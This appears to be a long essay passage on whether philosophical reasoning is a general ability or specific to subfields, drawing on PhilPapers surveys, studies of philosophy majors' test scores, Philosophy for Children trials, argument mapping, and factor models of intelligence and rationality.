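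The Warsaw students were beginners. Surveys of professional philosophers show what people believe after decades of work on a subject, and whether other philosophers agree with them.

David Bourget and David Chalmers ran two such surveys for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. In 2009, 931 philosophers at 99 departments answered 30 questions. In 2020, 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited answered up to 100 questions. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) matched each question with its specialty and compared specialists with everyone else. The table gives some of the 2020 results, excluding people who chose none of the main answers.

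| Specialty | Answer | Specialists | Other philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of religion | God exists | 78% | 17% |
| Aesthetics | Aesthetic value is objective | 75% | 53% |
| Decision theory | Take one box in Newcomb's problem | 23% | 46% |
| Epistemology | Knowledge is justified true belief | 20% | 30% |
| Normative ethics | Push the man off the footbridge to save five | 24% | 29% |
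| Ethics and related fields | Enter the Experience Machine | 13% | 16% |

The gap on God's existence was similarly large in 2009, when 79% of specialists and 13% of other philosophers were theists. The gap on Newcomb's problem grew from 11 points in 2009 to 23 in 2020, but the increase may be due to chance, because only 31 decision theorists took part in the first survey and 48 in the second.

If a general ability led philosophers to the right answers outside their own fields, they should mostly agree with the specialists, at least once they knew the relevant arguments. They do on some questions, but on others the specialists' opinions don't seem to spread even to neighbouring fields. Epistemologists, for example, study rational belief, a subject close to the rational choice that decision theorists study. But at about a hundred leading departments in 2020, only 47% of epistemologists chose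 two boxes in Newcomb's problem, compared with 73% of decision theorists. One box was the choice of 32% of epistemologists and 28% of all philosophers, compared with 23% of decision theorists.

Decision theorists may know more because they have spent years on such problems, and someone who has thought about Newcomb's problem for an afternoon may have missed something. If so, the gap reflects real expertise that is limited to a subfield. But someone convinced that taking one box is right will see the same figures as a sign that specialists have reasoned their way into a mistake.

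Selection is a more natural explanation in the philosophy of religion. People who believe in God have an obvious reason to spend their careers thinking about God, and most atheists would rather work on something else, so the specialists could have held their views before they read the arguments. Personality might also influence both what philosophers believe and what they study, and Yaden and Anderson have investigated whether psychological traits predict philosophers' views.

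Specialists might also share opinions because they learn from each other. A graduate student in decision theory reads the books her supervisor recommends, meets other decision theorists at conferences, and may find that nearly everyone she respects takes two boxes. This applies the Warsaw researchers' explanation to a later stage of education. The explanation has limits, because most philosophers have presumably studied Gettier cases, yet 30% of those outside epistemology accept the definition of knowledge that these cases are supposed to refute.

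Bourget and Chalmers say they cannot tell from their data whether specialising changes people's views or people's views lead them to specialise. Among philosophers who answered both of their surveys, eleven years apart, the proportion of theists rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and the gap between the two answers to Newcomb's problem did not change. Individual changes of mind in opposite directions may have cancelled out. But if established philosophers rarely change their minds, the differences between specialists and others must arise mostly before or during graduate school, when the effects of selection and teaching are hardest to tell apart.

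Another result from 2009 is easier to interpret as a sign of knowledge. Specialists rejected the choice they were offered 15.4% of the time, compared with 12.2% for other philosophers. They said, for example, that the question was too unclear or that both answers were partly right. Someone who knows a subject well should be better at noticing when a question treats two issues as one. Still, the difference is small, and it doesn't measure how well specialists would handle questions in other fields.

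### What philosophers' careers can show

Few philosophers work in only one area. In the 2020 survey, the 1,733 people who named their specialties listed 4,655 in total, or about 2.7 each. That average overstates their range, because the survey counted closely related fields separately. Someone who chose normative ethics, applied ethics and meta-ethics would count as having three specialties, but might have spent her whole career on moral questions.

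Some philosophers have done influential work on very different problems. Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem and devised the Experience Machine. Parfit shaped population ethics and wrote the teleportation case that the Warsaw researchers adapted. These careers show that one person can be very good at several kinds of philosophy, but not that skill in one helped with the others. Nozick and Parfit may have had exceptional general ability, or they may have learned each subject separately, which is how Kilov explains philosophers who work well in several areas.

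Publications are also a biased record of what philosophers can do. An epistemologist who tries ethics and makes no progress will probably not publish the result, so the record shows mostly successful attempts. Narrow careers are similarly weak evidence of narrow ability, because a young philosopher who needs a permanent job has good reason to keep writing about the problem she is known for, even if she could do equally good work on another.

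No one seems to have published a count of how many philosophers do respected work in distant subfields, though the records to produce one exist. Bourget and Chalmers used a publication database to assign philosophers to the broad area where they had published most, so that they could correct for differences in who answered the survey. The same database could show how often philosophers publish outside their main area.

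To judge whether learning one philosophical problem helps with another, how quickly philosophers learn a new field matters more than how many change fields. An epistemologist who moves into ethics may need two years of reading before she writes anything good. If equally able people from chemistry or history need five, her training in epistemology probably saved her some time, but if they also need two, it didn't help her learn faster.

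## Whether studying philosophy improves reasoning elsewhere

Philosophy departments have long told prospective students that the subject will make them better thinkers in general. If philosophy trains a general capacity, and especially if Williamson is right that philosophers rely on everyday judgment, philosophy students should improve on tests that contain no philosophy. Such tests also have an answer key, which thought experiments lack. But the general-capacity view could still be true if they didn't improve, since one ability might help with every philosophical problem and nothing else.

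### Good reasoners before the first lecture

American philosophy majors do very well on graduate and law school admission exams, as philosophers have pointed out since the 1980s. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) asked whether studying philosophy causes the high scores and concluded that the evidence did not settle the question. Most studies compared people who had studied philosophy with people who had not, so they could not separate the effects of the courses from differences in who chose to take them.

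Their own data showed how strong selection can be. They gave 157 students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course four questions with tempting wrong answers. One was what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place (second, not first). The students gave more correct answers than American adults at every level of education, including those with graduate degrees, although few can have studied philosophy before.

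Kerem Oktar and colleagues instead asked 137 students in an introductory ethics course and 62 psychology students for their views on twelve moral controversies, such as abortion and eating meat, at the start and end of a semester. The ethics students changed their views more, and by the end they said they relied less on intuition in forming them. Prinzing and Vazquez analysed questionnaires about thinking in general that Oktar's team had collected but not reported. The ethics students' general preference for deliberation had grown, but so had their preference for intuition, and their openness to evidence had not changed. The move away from intuition may therefore have been limited to moral questions like those in the course.

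Prinzing and Vazquez noted a similarity to the wider finding that learning in one area often does not transfer to others. They thought philosophy might be an exception, because there can be a philosophy of almost anything, including food and dating. They had no direct evidence that it was.

### The same students four years later

Prinzing and Vazquez had much better data for their next paper, *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (2025). It used surveys of 649,511 students, including 4,843 philosophy majors, at 804 American colleges. The surveys ran between 1990 and 2019, and students answered questions at the start of their first year and again at the end of their last.

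First-year students reported their scores on the SAT, a college admission test with verbal and mathematical sections. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 later reported any scores from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which graduate schools use, and the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which is mainly a test of logic. From 2010 onwards, students instead rated themselves on two scales. On the Habits of Mind scale, they rated how often they did things such as support their opinions with a logical argument or explore a topic that no class required. On the Pluralistic Orientation scale, they rated qualities such as their openness to having their views challenged. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* lists the questions for both scales.

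Here too, students who chose philosophy already differed from other students. A student who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy, and one who scored that much higher on Habits of Mind had 34% greater odds. Mathematics scores made no significant difference. Prinzing and Vazquez therefore adjusted the final results for where students had started, using SAT scores for the exams and first-year answers for the two scales.

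| Measure | Philosophy majors, adjusted | Other students, adjusted | Difference in standard deviations | Rank of philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (maximum 800) | 573 | 540 | 0.48 | 1st of 57 majors |
| GRE Quantitative | not given | not given | not significant | 30th of 57 |
| LSAT (maximum 180) | 157 | 155 | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| Habits of Mind | not given | not given | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
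| Pluralistic Orientation | not given | not given | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

A difference of 0.48 standard deviations means that the average philosophy major did better than about 68% of other students after the adjustment. If 33 points equals 0.48 standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 69 points. That is probably the spread among students with the same SAT scores. The spread among everyone who takes the GRE is wider, so the same advantage would be smaller in standard deviations if measured against that group.

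### What adjusting for an earlier score does

To see how the adjustment works, suppose philosophy majors average 600 on the verbal section of the SAT and other students average 500. Four years later, they average 590 and 480 on the verbal section of the GRE, a gap of 110 points. Suppose also that among students with the same major, each extra SAT point goes with 0.8 extra GRE points. We would then expect a GRE gap of 80 points from the SAT gap alone. The adjustment subtracts these 80 points, leaving 30 as the apparent benefit of philosophy.

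Some of the 30 points may reflect ability the philosophy majors already had when they arrived. SAT scores depend partly on luck, such as how well a student slept, and that luck doesn't carry over to the GRE four years later. Suppose that each extra point of real verbal ability at eighteen predicts a full extra point on the GRE, but each extra SAT point predicts only 0.8 because of this luck. Luck averages out in a large group, so the philosophy majors' 100-point lead on the SAT was real, and they would have had the same lead on the GRE without studying philosophy. The adjustment removed only 80 of those points, so in this example 20 of the remaining 30 came from ability they already had, and philosophy contributed 10.

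This problem should favour any major that attracts students with high verbal scores. In the figures Prinzing and Vazquez collected for their review, students who intended to study philosophy or religion ranked seventh out of 38 groups on the SAT's reading and writing section. If luck in the SAT were the whole explanation, some of the six higher-scoring groups should have finished ahead of philosophy after the adjustment. None did, although the comparison is rough because it combines philosophy with religion and uses students from later years.

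The adjustment also can't remove differences that the SAT doesn't measure. Two students might have the same SAT scores, although one has spent her evenings at a debating club and would already do better on the LSAT. If debaters tend to choose philosophy, the adjusted advantage of philosophy majors will partly reflect what they learned at the club. The SAT has no section devoted to logical reasoning, and Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge this weakness. Many American students also choose philosophy only after taking a course in it, and those who find they are good at analysing arguments are presumably more likely to stay.

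As a check, Prinzing and Vazquez used a second method that adjusted for family income, parents' education, religion, politics and several other characteristics. The estimated benefits were similar, at about 30 points on the GRE's verbal section, 2 points on the LSAT and 0.3 standard deviations on each scale. This makes family background an unlikely explanation, but the second method, like the first, can't adjust for an aptitude that nobody measured.

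The comparison could also be skewed because only some students take the GRE or LSAT. Philosophy would look better than it is if only its best majors took these exams while average students in other subjects took them too. SAT scores should then be a stronger predictor of taking the exams among philosophy majors than among other students, but Prinzing and Vazquez found no sign of this. However, philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and students who have wanted to be lawyers for years may prepare harder for it.

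In the discussion under Daily Nous' *How to Show that Studying Philosophy Improves Thinking Skills*, Chris Surprenant of the University of New Orleans noted that students often exaggerate their academic results. He thought this would matter only if philosophy students exaggerated more than others, and he saw no reason to expect that. But any errors in the reported SAT scores also make them even less precise, so adjusting for them removes less of the original gap than it should.

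Random assignment would avoid most of these problems. The philosopher David Wallace suggested offering students who plan to major in philosophy perhaps $50,000 each to accept a coin toss. Those who got heads would promise never to take another philosophy course, and researchers would compare the two groups three years later. A cheaper version would pay students to sign up for a single course until it had at least twice as many applicants as places, and then fill the places by lottery.

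Until someone runs such an experiment, the 2025 study is the best evidence available on university students, and it makes some real benefit more likely than not. The benefit is also fairly specific. Philosophy majors did better than others in verbal and logical reasoning but about average in mathematics. Similarly, the graduate students Lehman and colleagues tested improved mainly at the kinds of reasoning their fields required. Philosophy students spend years reading difficult prose and looking for gaps in arguments. The LSAT tests much the same skills, so a higher score on it may be closer to near transfer than its lack of philosophy suggests. This explanation also fits a study of trainee teachers in Colombia, cited by Prinzing and Vazquez, in which studying philosophy seemed to improve scores on a test of reconstructing and evaluating the arguments in a text.

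### Philosophy lessons for children

Schools can assign pupils at random more easily than universities can, and two English trials have done so. Both tested Philosophy for Children, a programme in which a class sits in a circle, hears a story or watches a short film, then discusses a question it has chosen about an idea such as truth or fairness. Pupils must give reasons for their opinions, and teachers encourage them to offer counterexamples and change their minds when they hear a good argument.

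*Philosophy for Children* (Gorard, Siddiqui and See, 2015) reported on the smaller trial, of 3,159 pupils aged about eight to ten. Reading, writing and mathematics results came from national tests of the 1,529 older pupils. Both year groups took the Cognitive Abilities Test, a general test of reasoning. *Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021) reported on the larger trial. That trial's entry in the public registry ISRCTN, *Evaluation of the effectiveness of philosophy for children* (2017), gives a final enrolment of 7,677 pupils, but Daily Nous' *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* (2021) put the number at 3,601. The effects in the table are in standard deviations.

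| | Smaller trial | Larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with the programme | 22 | 75 |
| Schools without it | 26 | 123 |
| Time before the final tests | About one year | About two years |
| Effect on reading | 0.12 | No evidence of any |
| Effect on mathematics | 0.10 | No evidence of any |
| Effect on writing | 0.03 | Not an outcome |
| Effect on the reasoning test | 0.07 | Not an outcome |

Gorard and colleagues equated the gains in reading and mathematics with about two months of extra progress. But the philosophy group had started behind the comparison group. In reading, its gain consisted of narrowing the gap from 0.16 standard deviations before the trial to 0.04 at the end.

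Inglis (2015), in *Does teaching philosophy to children improve their reading, writing and mathematics achievement?*, pointed out that we should expect some catching up anyway because of regression to the mean. A group with a low average on one test has probably had some bad luck, and is unlikely to have as much on the next. Inglis thought the results were exactly what one would expect if the lessons had no effect.

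Regression to the mean explains only about half the reading gain. The spread of the individual gains implies a correlation of about 0.6 between pupils' reading scores before and after the programme, so the initial gap of 0.16 standard deviations between the two groups should have shrunk to about 0.10 without any philosophy, but it shrank to 0.04. The same calculation explains about half the gain in mathematics and all of the tiny gain in writing. The remaining gains in reading and mathematics are about 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The researchers assigned whole schools, not individual pupils, to the programme, and with only 48 schools, chance had already produced the gap of 0.16 before the first lesson.

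There are other reasons for caution. Children eligible for free school meals showed the largest gain in reading (0.29), but the starting gap in that group was also unusually large (0.30). These children showed no gain on the reasoning test. Among all pupils, the effect on spatial reasoning (0.07) was almost as large as the effect on verbal reasoning (0.08), and it is hard to see how conversations about friendship would improve spatial reasoning.

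The Education Endowment Foundation paid for both trials, and its *Philosophy for Children effectiveness trial* gives the larger one the charity's highest rating for reliability. Pupils in that trial did no better in reading or mathematics, and the programme had no measurable effect on how well they thought they could explain their ideas or work with people who disagreed with them. Their teachers were much more positive, and 93% believed pupils had become better at expressing their views clearly.

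The simpler explanation for the trials' different results is that the gains in the smaller trial came mostly from regression to the mean and chance. The larger trial may instead have found nothing because many schools did not teach the programme properly. After two years, 35 of the 75 schools were not delivering it at the expected level, and six of these had not delivered it at all. The foundation also now calls the smaller trial an efficacy trial, meaning a test under favourable conditions. But Gorard and colleagues had described it as a test of whether the programme could work at scale, so conditions in the two trials may not have differed very much.

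The larger trial did not test reasoning, which is the most serious limitation for the question of a general capacity. The trial gives good reason to doubt that about an hour of philosophy a week improves children's reading and arithmetic, but whether philosophy improves their reasoning is still uncertain.

### Critical-thinking courses and argument maps

Tests of critical thinking, in which people assess arguments and evidence, come closer to measuring what philosophers claim to teach. Prinzing and Vazquez summarise several decades of research on them. According to a 2016 meta-analysis by Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel, students in all kinds of subjects make small to moderate gains in critical thinking during college. But in 2007 Claudia María Álvarez Ortiz combined 52 studies and found no support for the claim that students in philosophy courses improve more than students in other courses.

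This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 study, in which philosophy majors came first. The amount of philosophy may explain the difference, since a major takes years and the courses in such studies often last a single semester. The 2025 study's adjustment for SAT scores may also not have fully accounted for stronger reasoners choosing philosophy. In a 2014 comparison by Brian Burke and colleagues, philosophy students had better critical-thinking skills than psychology students both before and after a semester, but neither group improved significantly.

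Ortiz did find substantially larger gains when courses used argument mapping, which means drawing an argument's structure as a diagram. A map of the objection to average utilitarianism would have the conclusion, that the theory is false, in a box at the top. Two linked boxes below it would contain the premises:

- If average utilitarianism is true, adding people in slightly milder agony to a population in agony is an improvement.
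- Adding those people is not an improvement.

The link shows that the argument depends on both premises. A student who wants to defend the theory can see that she has to attack one of them, not just object to the conclusion.

In a 2018 study, Simon Cullen and colleagues compared students in a philosophy course built around argument mapping with students who had wanted to take the course but could not get a place. Because both groups were interested in the course, selection bias is less of a concern than usual. Over a semester, the students who learned mapping improved substantially more on logical reasoning puzzles. Independent judges also gave their final papers higher marks for clarity, structure and understanding of the relevant arguments.

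Christopher Dwyer and colleagues had less encouraging results in 2015. Students who began a critical-thinking course with poor skills appeared to benefit from mapping, while those with strong skills got worse. Prinzing and Vazquez suggest that the technique may hold good students back. But regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, since the highest scorers on the first test were probably lucky and the lowest scorers unlucky.

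Students usually learn argument mapping in groups, and people tend to reason better in groups, so part of the benefit may come from discussion. Journals are also less likely to publish studies in which a technique fails. Even so, the evidence for mapping is stronger than the evidence for philosophy courses in general, which suggests that how a course is taught matters more than whether it is a philosophy course.

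None of these comparisons shows whether students learn critical thinking better in a separate course or within a subject, which is the practical side of the dispute between Ennis and McPeck. Ortiz compared philosophy with other courses, but a philosophy department can teach in either way. A logic class may draw its examples from politics and medicine, while a seminar on Aristotle may never mention reasoning as a topic. The success of mapping somewhat favours Ennis, because the same kind of diagram works for an argument about anything. To compare the two approaches directly, researchers could teach mapping to one group with examples from many fields and to another with examples from ethics alone, then test both on arguments from economics.

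### From a reasoning test back to philosophy

Even if studying philosophy raises LSAT scores, it is unclear whether taking only ethics courses would make a student better at Newcomb's problem.

A reasoning test supplies much of what a student has to work out for herself in philosophy. In one question from a logic test that the philosopher Nick Byrd used, people are told that all laloobays are rich and that Sandy is a laloobay, and are asked whether it follows that Sandy is rich. The question includes the premises and specifies what to do with them. A student working on Newcomb's problem has to find a reason to reject one of two good arguments without being told where to look. In population ethics, she may have to invent the theory and then think of a case that refutes it.

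A score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with solving problems. Four years of reading difficult books should enlarge a student's vocabulary, which would help on the verbal part of the GRE. A larger vocabulary would also help her read an unfamiliar paper on decision theory, but not necessarily find the mistake in it. The Habits of Mind scale is even further from measuring philosophical skill. Students report how often they support their opinions with arguments, and philosophy majors may do so more often simply because their essays require it.

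Prinzing and Vazquez reanalysed Byrd's data from 678 people and found that those who had studied philosophy usually did better on tests of logic and reflection than others with the same level of education. But the difference disappeared among people with doctorates or professional degrees, where philosophers, doctors and lawyers all scored close to the maximum. If these tests measured most of what makes someone good at philosophy, the doctors and lawyers should be about as good at it as the philosophers. Williamson's view allows for this, but the tests can't confirm it when all three groups get nearly full marks.

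The final papers in Cullen's study are better evidence, because the students had to write philosophy. But they wrote the papers for the same course where they had learned to map arguments, so the higher marks don't show how they would handle a problem from another field.

If studying philosophy doesn't improve children's arithmetic, that doesn't show that philosophical skills are problem-specific. A ten-year-old who has learned to ask what "fair" means may also have become better at asking what "know" means, and an arithmetic test would not measure that.

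## How people differ in the abilities philosophy draws on

In training studies, researchers check whether improving at one kind of thinking makes people better at another. It is easier to test a large group once and see whether the people who are good at one kind of thinking also tend to be good at others. Psychologists have done this with intelligence tests for over a century and have nearly always found that they do, a result called the positive manifold. For instance, people who know more words also tend to be better at completing patterns of shapes.

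Scores in different branches of philosophy might also correlate. As the example of Ana, Ben and Carla showed, that would not mean that people use a single ability.

### How to find a general factor

Suppose several hundred people take tests in four branches of philosophy, and their scores have these invented correlations.

| | Decision theory | Ethics | Metaphysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemology | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
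| Decision theory | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Ethics | | | 0.30 |

A general factor can summarise all six numbers. Imagine that each person has one general score, *g*, and that each test score combines *g* with something that matters only for that test:

score on test *i* = λᵢ × *g* + the part specific to test *i*

The number λᵢ is the test's loading, which measures how closely the test follows *g*. If scores are in standard deviations and the specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for epistemology, 0.7 for decision theory, 0.6 for ethics and 0.5 for metaphysics reproduce the whole table. For example, the correlation between epistemology and decision theory is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

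Researchers start with the correlations and have to work backwards. To find the loading for epistemology, they can multiply its correlations with decision theory and ethics, then divide by the correlation between those two. The other loadings cancel out:

(0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64 = 0.8²

The squared loading is also the share of the variance in epistemology scores that *g* accounts for. This share averages about 44% across the four tests. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the usual share for intelligence tests is 40% to 60%.

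A single factor doesn't fit every set of correlations. When it does fit, you can split the four tests into two pairs in any way, multiply the correlations within each pair, and get the same answer. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. If the subfield view is right and a second ethics test replaces the metaphysics test, the two ethics tests should correlate more strongly than their loadings on *g* predict, so the products will no longer match.

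### The same correlations without a single ability

Most psychologists treat *g* as a cause of good performance, but it could be only a summary of that performance. Godfrey Thomson showed early in the twentieth century that a general factor can appear without a general ability. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that he supposed each test draws on a sample of many small elements, which he called bonds.

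Suppose that philosophy draws on 10,000 small skills, and that being good at one of them tells you nothing about how good someone is at the rest. The epistemology test uses a random 6,400 of them, decision theory 4,900, ethics 3,600 and metaphysics 2,500. The epistemology and decision theory tests will then have about 3,136 skills in common. If a test score is the sum of the skills the test uses, the correlation is:

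3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56

The other five correlations also match the table. A researcher would find a general factor even though these people have no general ability.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that in Thomson's model the correlations between tests would disappear if each test measured only one thing, but such pure tests seem impossible to make. It also credits an early version of the model to Thorndike, who explained transfer between tasks by their identical elements. In *Attention control and process overlap theory*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2022) discuss a recent related model, in which tests share some processes that are useful for almost all tasks and others that are specific to one kind of task.

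In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. A simplified version for the four branches of philosophy is:

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + 0.14 × (the sum of the other three abilities)

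Here *x*ᵢ is the level an ability finally reaches and *K*ᵢ is the level it would have reached without help from the others. If the four values of *K* vary equally between people and are unrelated, each pair of final abilities correlates at about 0.42, the average of the six correlations in the table. If some abilities help more than others, the model can match the table exactly.

There is some evidence that abilities develop in this way. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit et al., 2017) tested the vocabulary and reasoning of 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and better reasoners gained more vocabulary. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern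 in 227 children aged six to eight. But neither study trained anyone, so something else, such as how much people read, could have influenced both kinds of progress.

The three explanations predict different effects of training. If a single ability causes the correlations, an ethics course can help with epistemology only by improving that ability. In Thomson's model, a course that improved every skill used in decision theory would also improve 49% of the skills used in epistemology, while practising one small skill would do very little. In the mutualism example, a course that raised *K* for ethics by ten points would eventually raise ethics by 10.9 points and each of the other abilities by 2.1. Music lessons and memory training have had almost no effect on other abilities, so any help that training in one area of philosophy gives to another is probably weak, slow or limited to closely related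 skills.

Thomson's model is closest to the bundle view, which allows skill to carry over between problems that share a concept. If enough problems share enough concepts, a bundle of separate skills will look like a general capacity on any set of tests.

### Reflection and intelligence

Philosophers often have to doubt the first answer that occurs to them. Psychologists measure something similar with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose three questions have tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The right answer is 5 cents.

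*Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* (Byrd 2022) reports that people who correctly answer questions testing reflection while thinking aloud usually reconsider their first answer or give reasons for another. People who do well on mathematical questions of this type also tend to do well on similar questions about logic, physics and probability. This makes reflection a plausible part of a general philosophical capacity.

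Cognitive reflection may not be distinct from intelligence. *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (2022) combined studies with up to 20,307 participants and found no evidence of a separate reflection factor. Intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69% of the variance in reflection scores. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports a similar result. Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh analysed tests taken by 1,570 twins and found that adding a separate factor for reflection explained their scores no better than general intelligence alone.

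### Rationality tests

Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak argue that intelligence tests miss much of what makes people rational. In BPS's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West put the correlations between intelligence and many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. With Toplak, they later combined 20 such tests into the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking.

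In a review of *The Rationality Quotient*, its developers' book about the new test, Ritchie (2017) pointed out that the test's total score correlated 0.695 with a short set of vocabulary and analogy tests. The two measures therefore shared about 48% of their variance, which Ritchie considered embarrassing for people who claimed to measure what intelligence tests miss.

But both sets of figures can be right. If 20 tests each correlate 0.30 with intelligence and 0.20 with each other, their total will correlate 0.61 with intelligence, because the influences specific to each test largely average out. Similarly, skill at Newcomb's problem might only weakly predict skill at any other single philosophical problem, even if total scores on a long and varied philosophy exam correlated strongly with intelligence.

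Ritchie also complained that the book barely examined whether the 20 tests share a general factor of their own. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, looked for one with four tests and 331 adults aged 18 to 35:

- In the conjunction test, people read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as likely, because it includes the second.
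- In the stereotype test, someone picks a person at random from a group of 996 women and four men. The description sounds like a man, but the person is probably a woman.
- In the card test, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule, as in the puzzle about vowels and even numbers.
- In the diagnosis test, people estimate the chance that a patient has a disease after a positive result. If 1% of people have skin cancer and a test is right 99.5% of the time, the chance is only 67%, because so few people have the disease to begin with.

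Scores on the conjunction and stereotype tests correlated at 0.49. Scores on the card test correlated at 0.29 with the conjunction test and 0.19 with the stereotype test. But people who did better on these three tests tended to give less accurate answers on the diagnosis test. Burgoyne and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.24 among the four tests, but they treat the three negative correlations with the diagnosis test as positive. Counting them as negative lowers the average to 0.09.

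Burgoyne and colleagues left out the diagnosis test and found a factor in the other three, with loadings of 0.86 for the conjunction test, 0.57 for the stereotype test and 0.33 for the card test. These loadings reproduce the three correlations, but almost any three tests have loadings that do, so the fit is not evidence of a single ability. The card test was also so hard that people averaged 0.74 correct answers out of ten.

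The factor correlated 0.54 with general intelligence, but the three tests still had something in common after intelligence was taken into account. This might be a disposition to think carefully, but Burgoyne and colleagues also mention learned rules for reasoning about probability and the similar format of the questions. If learned rules are responsible, the tests measure the kind of knowledge that statistics courses teach, and someone who had it might be no better than others at judging whether Smith has knowledge.

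Stanovich and West note that susceptibility to framing has little to do with intelligence when each person sees only one version of a question. Professional philosophers who give different verdicts in experiments when a case mentions deaths rather than lives saved may therefore still be better than most people at other kinds of reasoning.

### Wisdom in different situations

Rationality tests have correct answers, but many philosophical problems don't. Research on wisdom is closer to philosophy in this respect. The psychologist Igor Grossmann asks people to reflect on difficult situations and looks for signs of wise reasoning, such as admitting the limits of their knowledge and considering other people's perspectives. He has found that the same person reasons more wisely in some situations than in others. For example, he and Ethan Kross found that people reason more wisely about a friend's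 romantic troubles than about their own.

Wisdom can be a general trait even if people reason less wisely about their own problems than about a friend's. If everyone scored exactly three points lower on their own problems, the wisest people would still be the wisest, and scores in the two situations would correlate perfectly. Only a change in who does best between the two situations would refute a general trait. Similarly, a philosopher might reason worse about a theory she has defended for years than about somebody else's, and still reason better than her colleagues in both cases.

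Kristján Kristjánsson and his colleagues divide practical wisdom, in Aristotle's sense, into several functions, including noticing what matters morally in a situation and having emotions that suit it. Scores on these functions could form a single factor even if practical wisdom is not a single capacity, because the functions could share smaller skills or strengthen one another.

### What philosophers are like and what they believe

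Philosophers do well on reflection tests. In a 2010 study of more than 4,000 people, Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found that those with philosophical training scored higher than others with the same level of education. Byrd found a similar advantage in two studies, with 594 and 705 participants. In the first, a little over half of the participants had or were working towards a PhD in philosophy, and the average score on the original three questions was 2.34. Other researchers had found averages of 1.98 among Yale students and 1.39 among people who do small paid tasks online.

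In Byrd's second study, participants also took a new test with 14 less familiar and mostly non-mathematical questions. Among those with advanced training in philosophy, people who had studied it longer did better, but the number of courses they had taught made no difference. Studying philosophy may make people more reflective, or students who are less reflective may give it up sooner.

These findings concern ability, but not specifically philosophical ability. Byrd and others have also studied whether reflective people hold different philosophical *views*, which is easy to confuse with whether they are better philosophers. In Byrd's second study, the number of correct answers on the new test correlated at −0.35 with belief in God, 0.29 with the view that the mind is physical, and 0.19 with willingness to divert the runaway trolley. It had no correlation with preferring deontology to consequentialism,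 the view that only an act's results matter.

Most of the links with philosophical views disappeared when Byrd adjusted for factors such as education, personality, mathematical skill and open-mindedness. One that remained was between belief in God and the number of tempting wrong answers people chose. However, the main analysis included both this number and the number of correct answers, and their separate effects are hard to estimate because one number almost determines the other. Out of 14 answers, an average of 9.82 were correct and 3.85 were tempting but wrong, which leaves only 0.33 of any other kind. The link also appeared when Byrd used only the tempting wrong answers.

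Yaden and Anderson got a different result in *The psychology of philosophy*, which surveyed only philosophers. Among the 314 respondents, mostly professors, scores on the original reflection test had almost no correlation (0.03) with a group of views that includes belief in God and a non-physical mind. The difference may be partly because Byrd's samples also included people outside the profession. On the same three questions, the correlation between correct answers and belief in God was −0.08 in Byrd's first study and −0.26 in the second, which recruited a wider range of people.

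Yaden and Anderson found little connection between personality and philosophical views. Interest in numbers was a better predictor and had a correlation of 0.22 with consequentialism, but skill with numbers was not significantly related to consequentialism.

Even a strong correlation between reflection and atheism wouldn't show that atheists are better philosophers. Philosophers would first have to agree that atheism is true, or show that theists reason badly about the question. Reflective people might also be more likely to reject whatever those around them believe, which Byrd suggests is one reason the correlation varies between countries.

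Philosophical views can also group into factors. Among the philosophers Yaden and Anderson surveyed, naturalism, which holds roughly that philosophy should be continuous with science, had a correlation of 0.54 with the view that the mind is physical. The two views fit well together, so we would expect people who accept one to tend to accept the other. But a person could hold both and argue badly for each. For the same reason, comparing specialists' opinions with those of other philosophers gives only limited evidence about skill.

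### A test across the branches of philosophy

No one seems to have given a large group of people problems from several branches of philosophy, graded their reasoning and examined how the scores correlate across branches. Such a study is possible, but it would be a lot of work.

The researchers could use problems from epistemology, decision theory, ethics and metaphysics. They would need different kinds of task in each branch, such as finding the flaw in an argument, thinking of a counterexample and proposing a theory. Otherwise they could not tell whether a person who does well is good at ethics or at finding counterexamples. Two problems of each of these three kinds in every branch would make 24 problems. At 20 minutes each, they would take eight hours, which is how long participants spent on the testing programme that supplied Burgoyne and colleagues' data.

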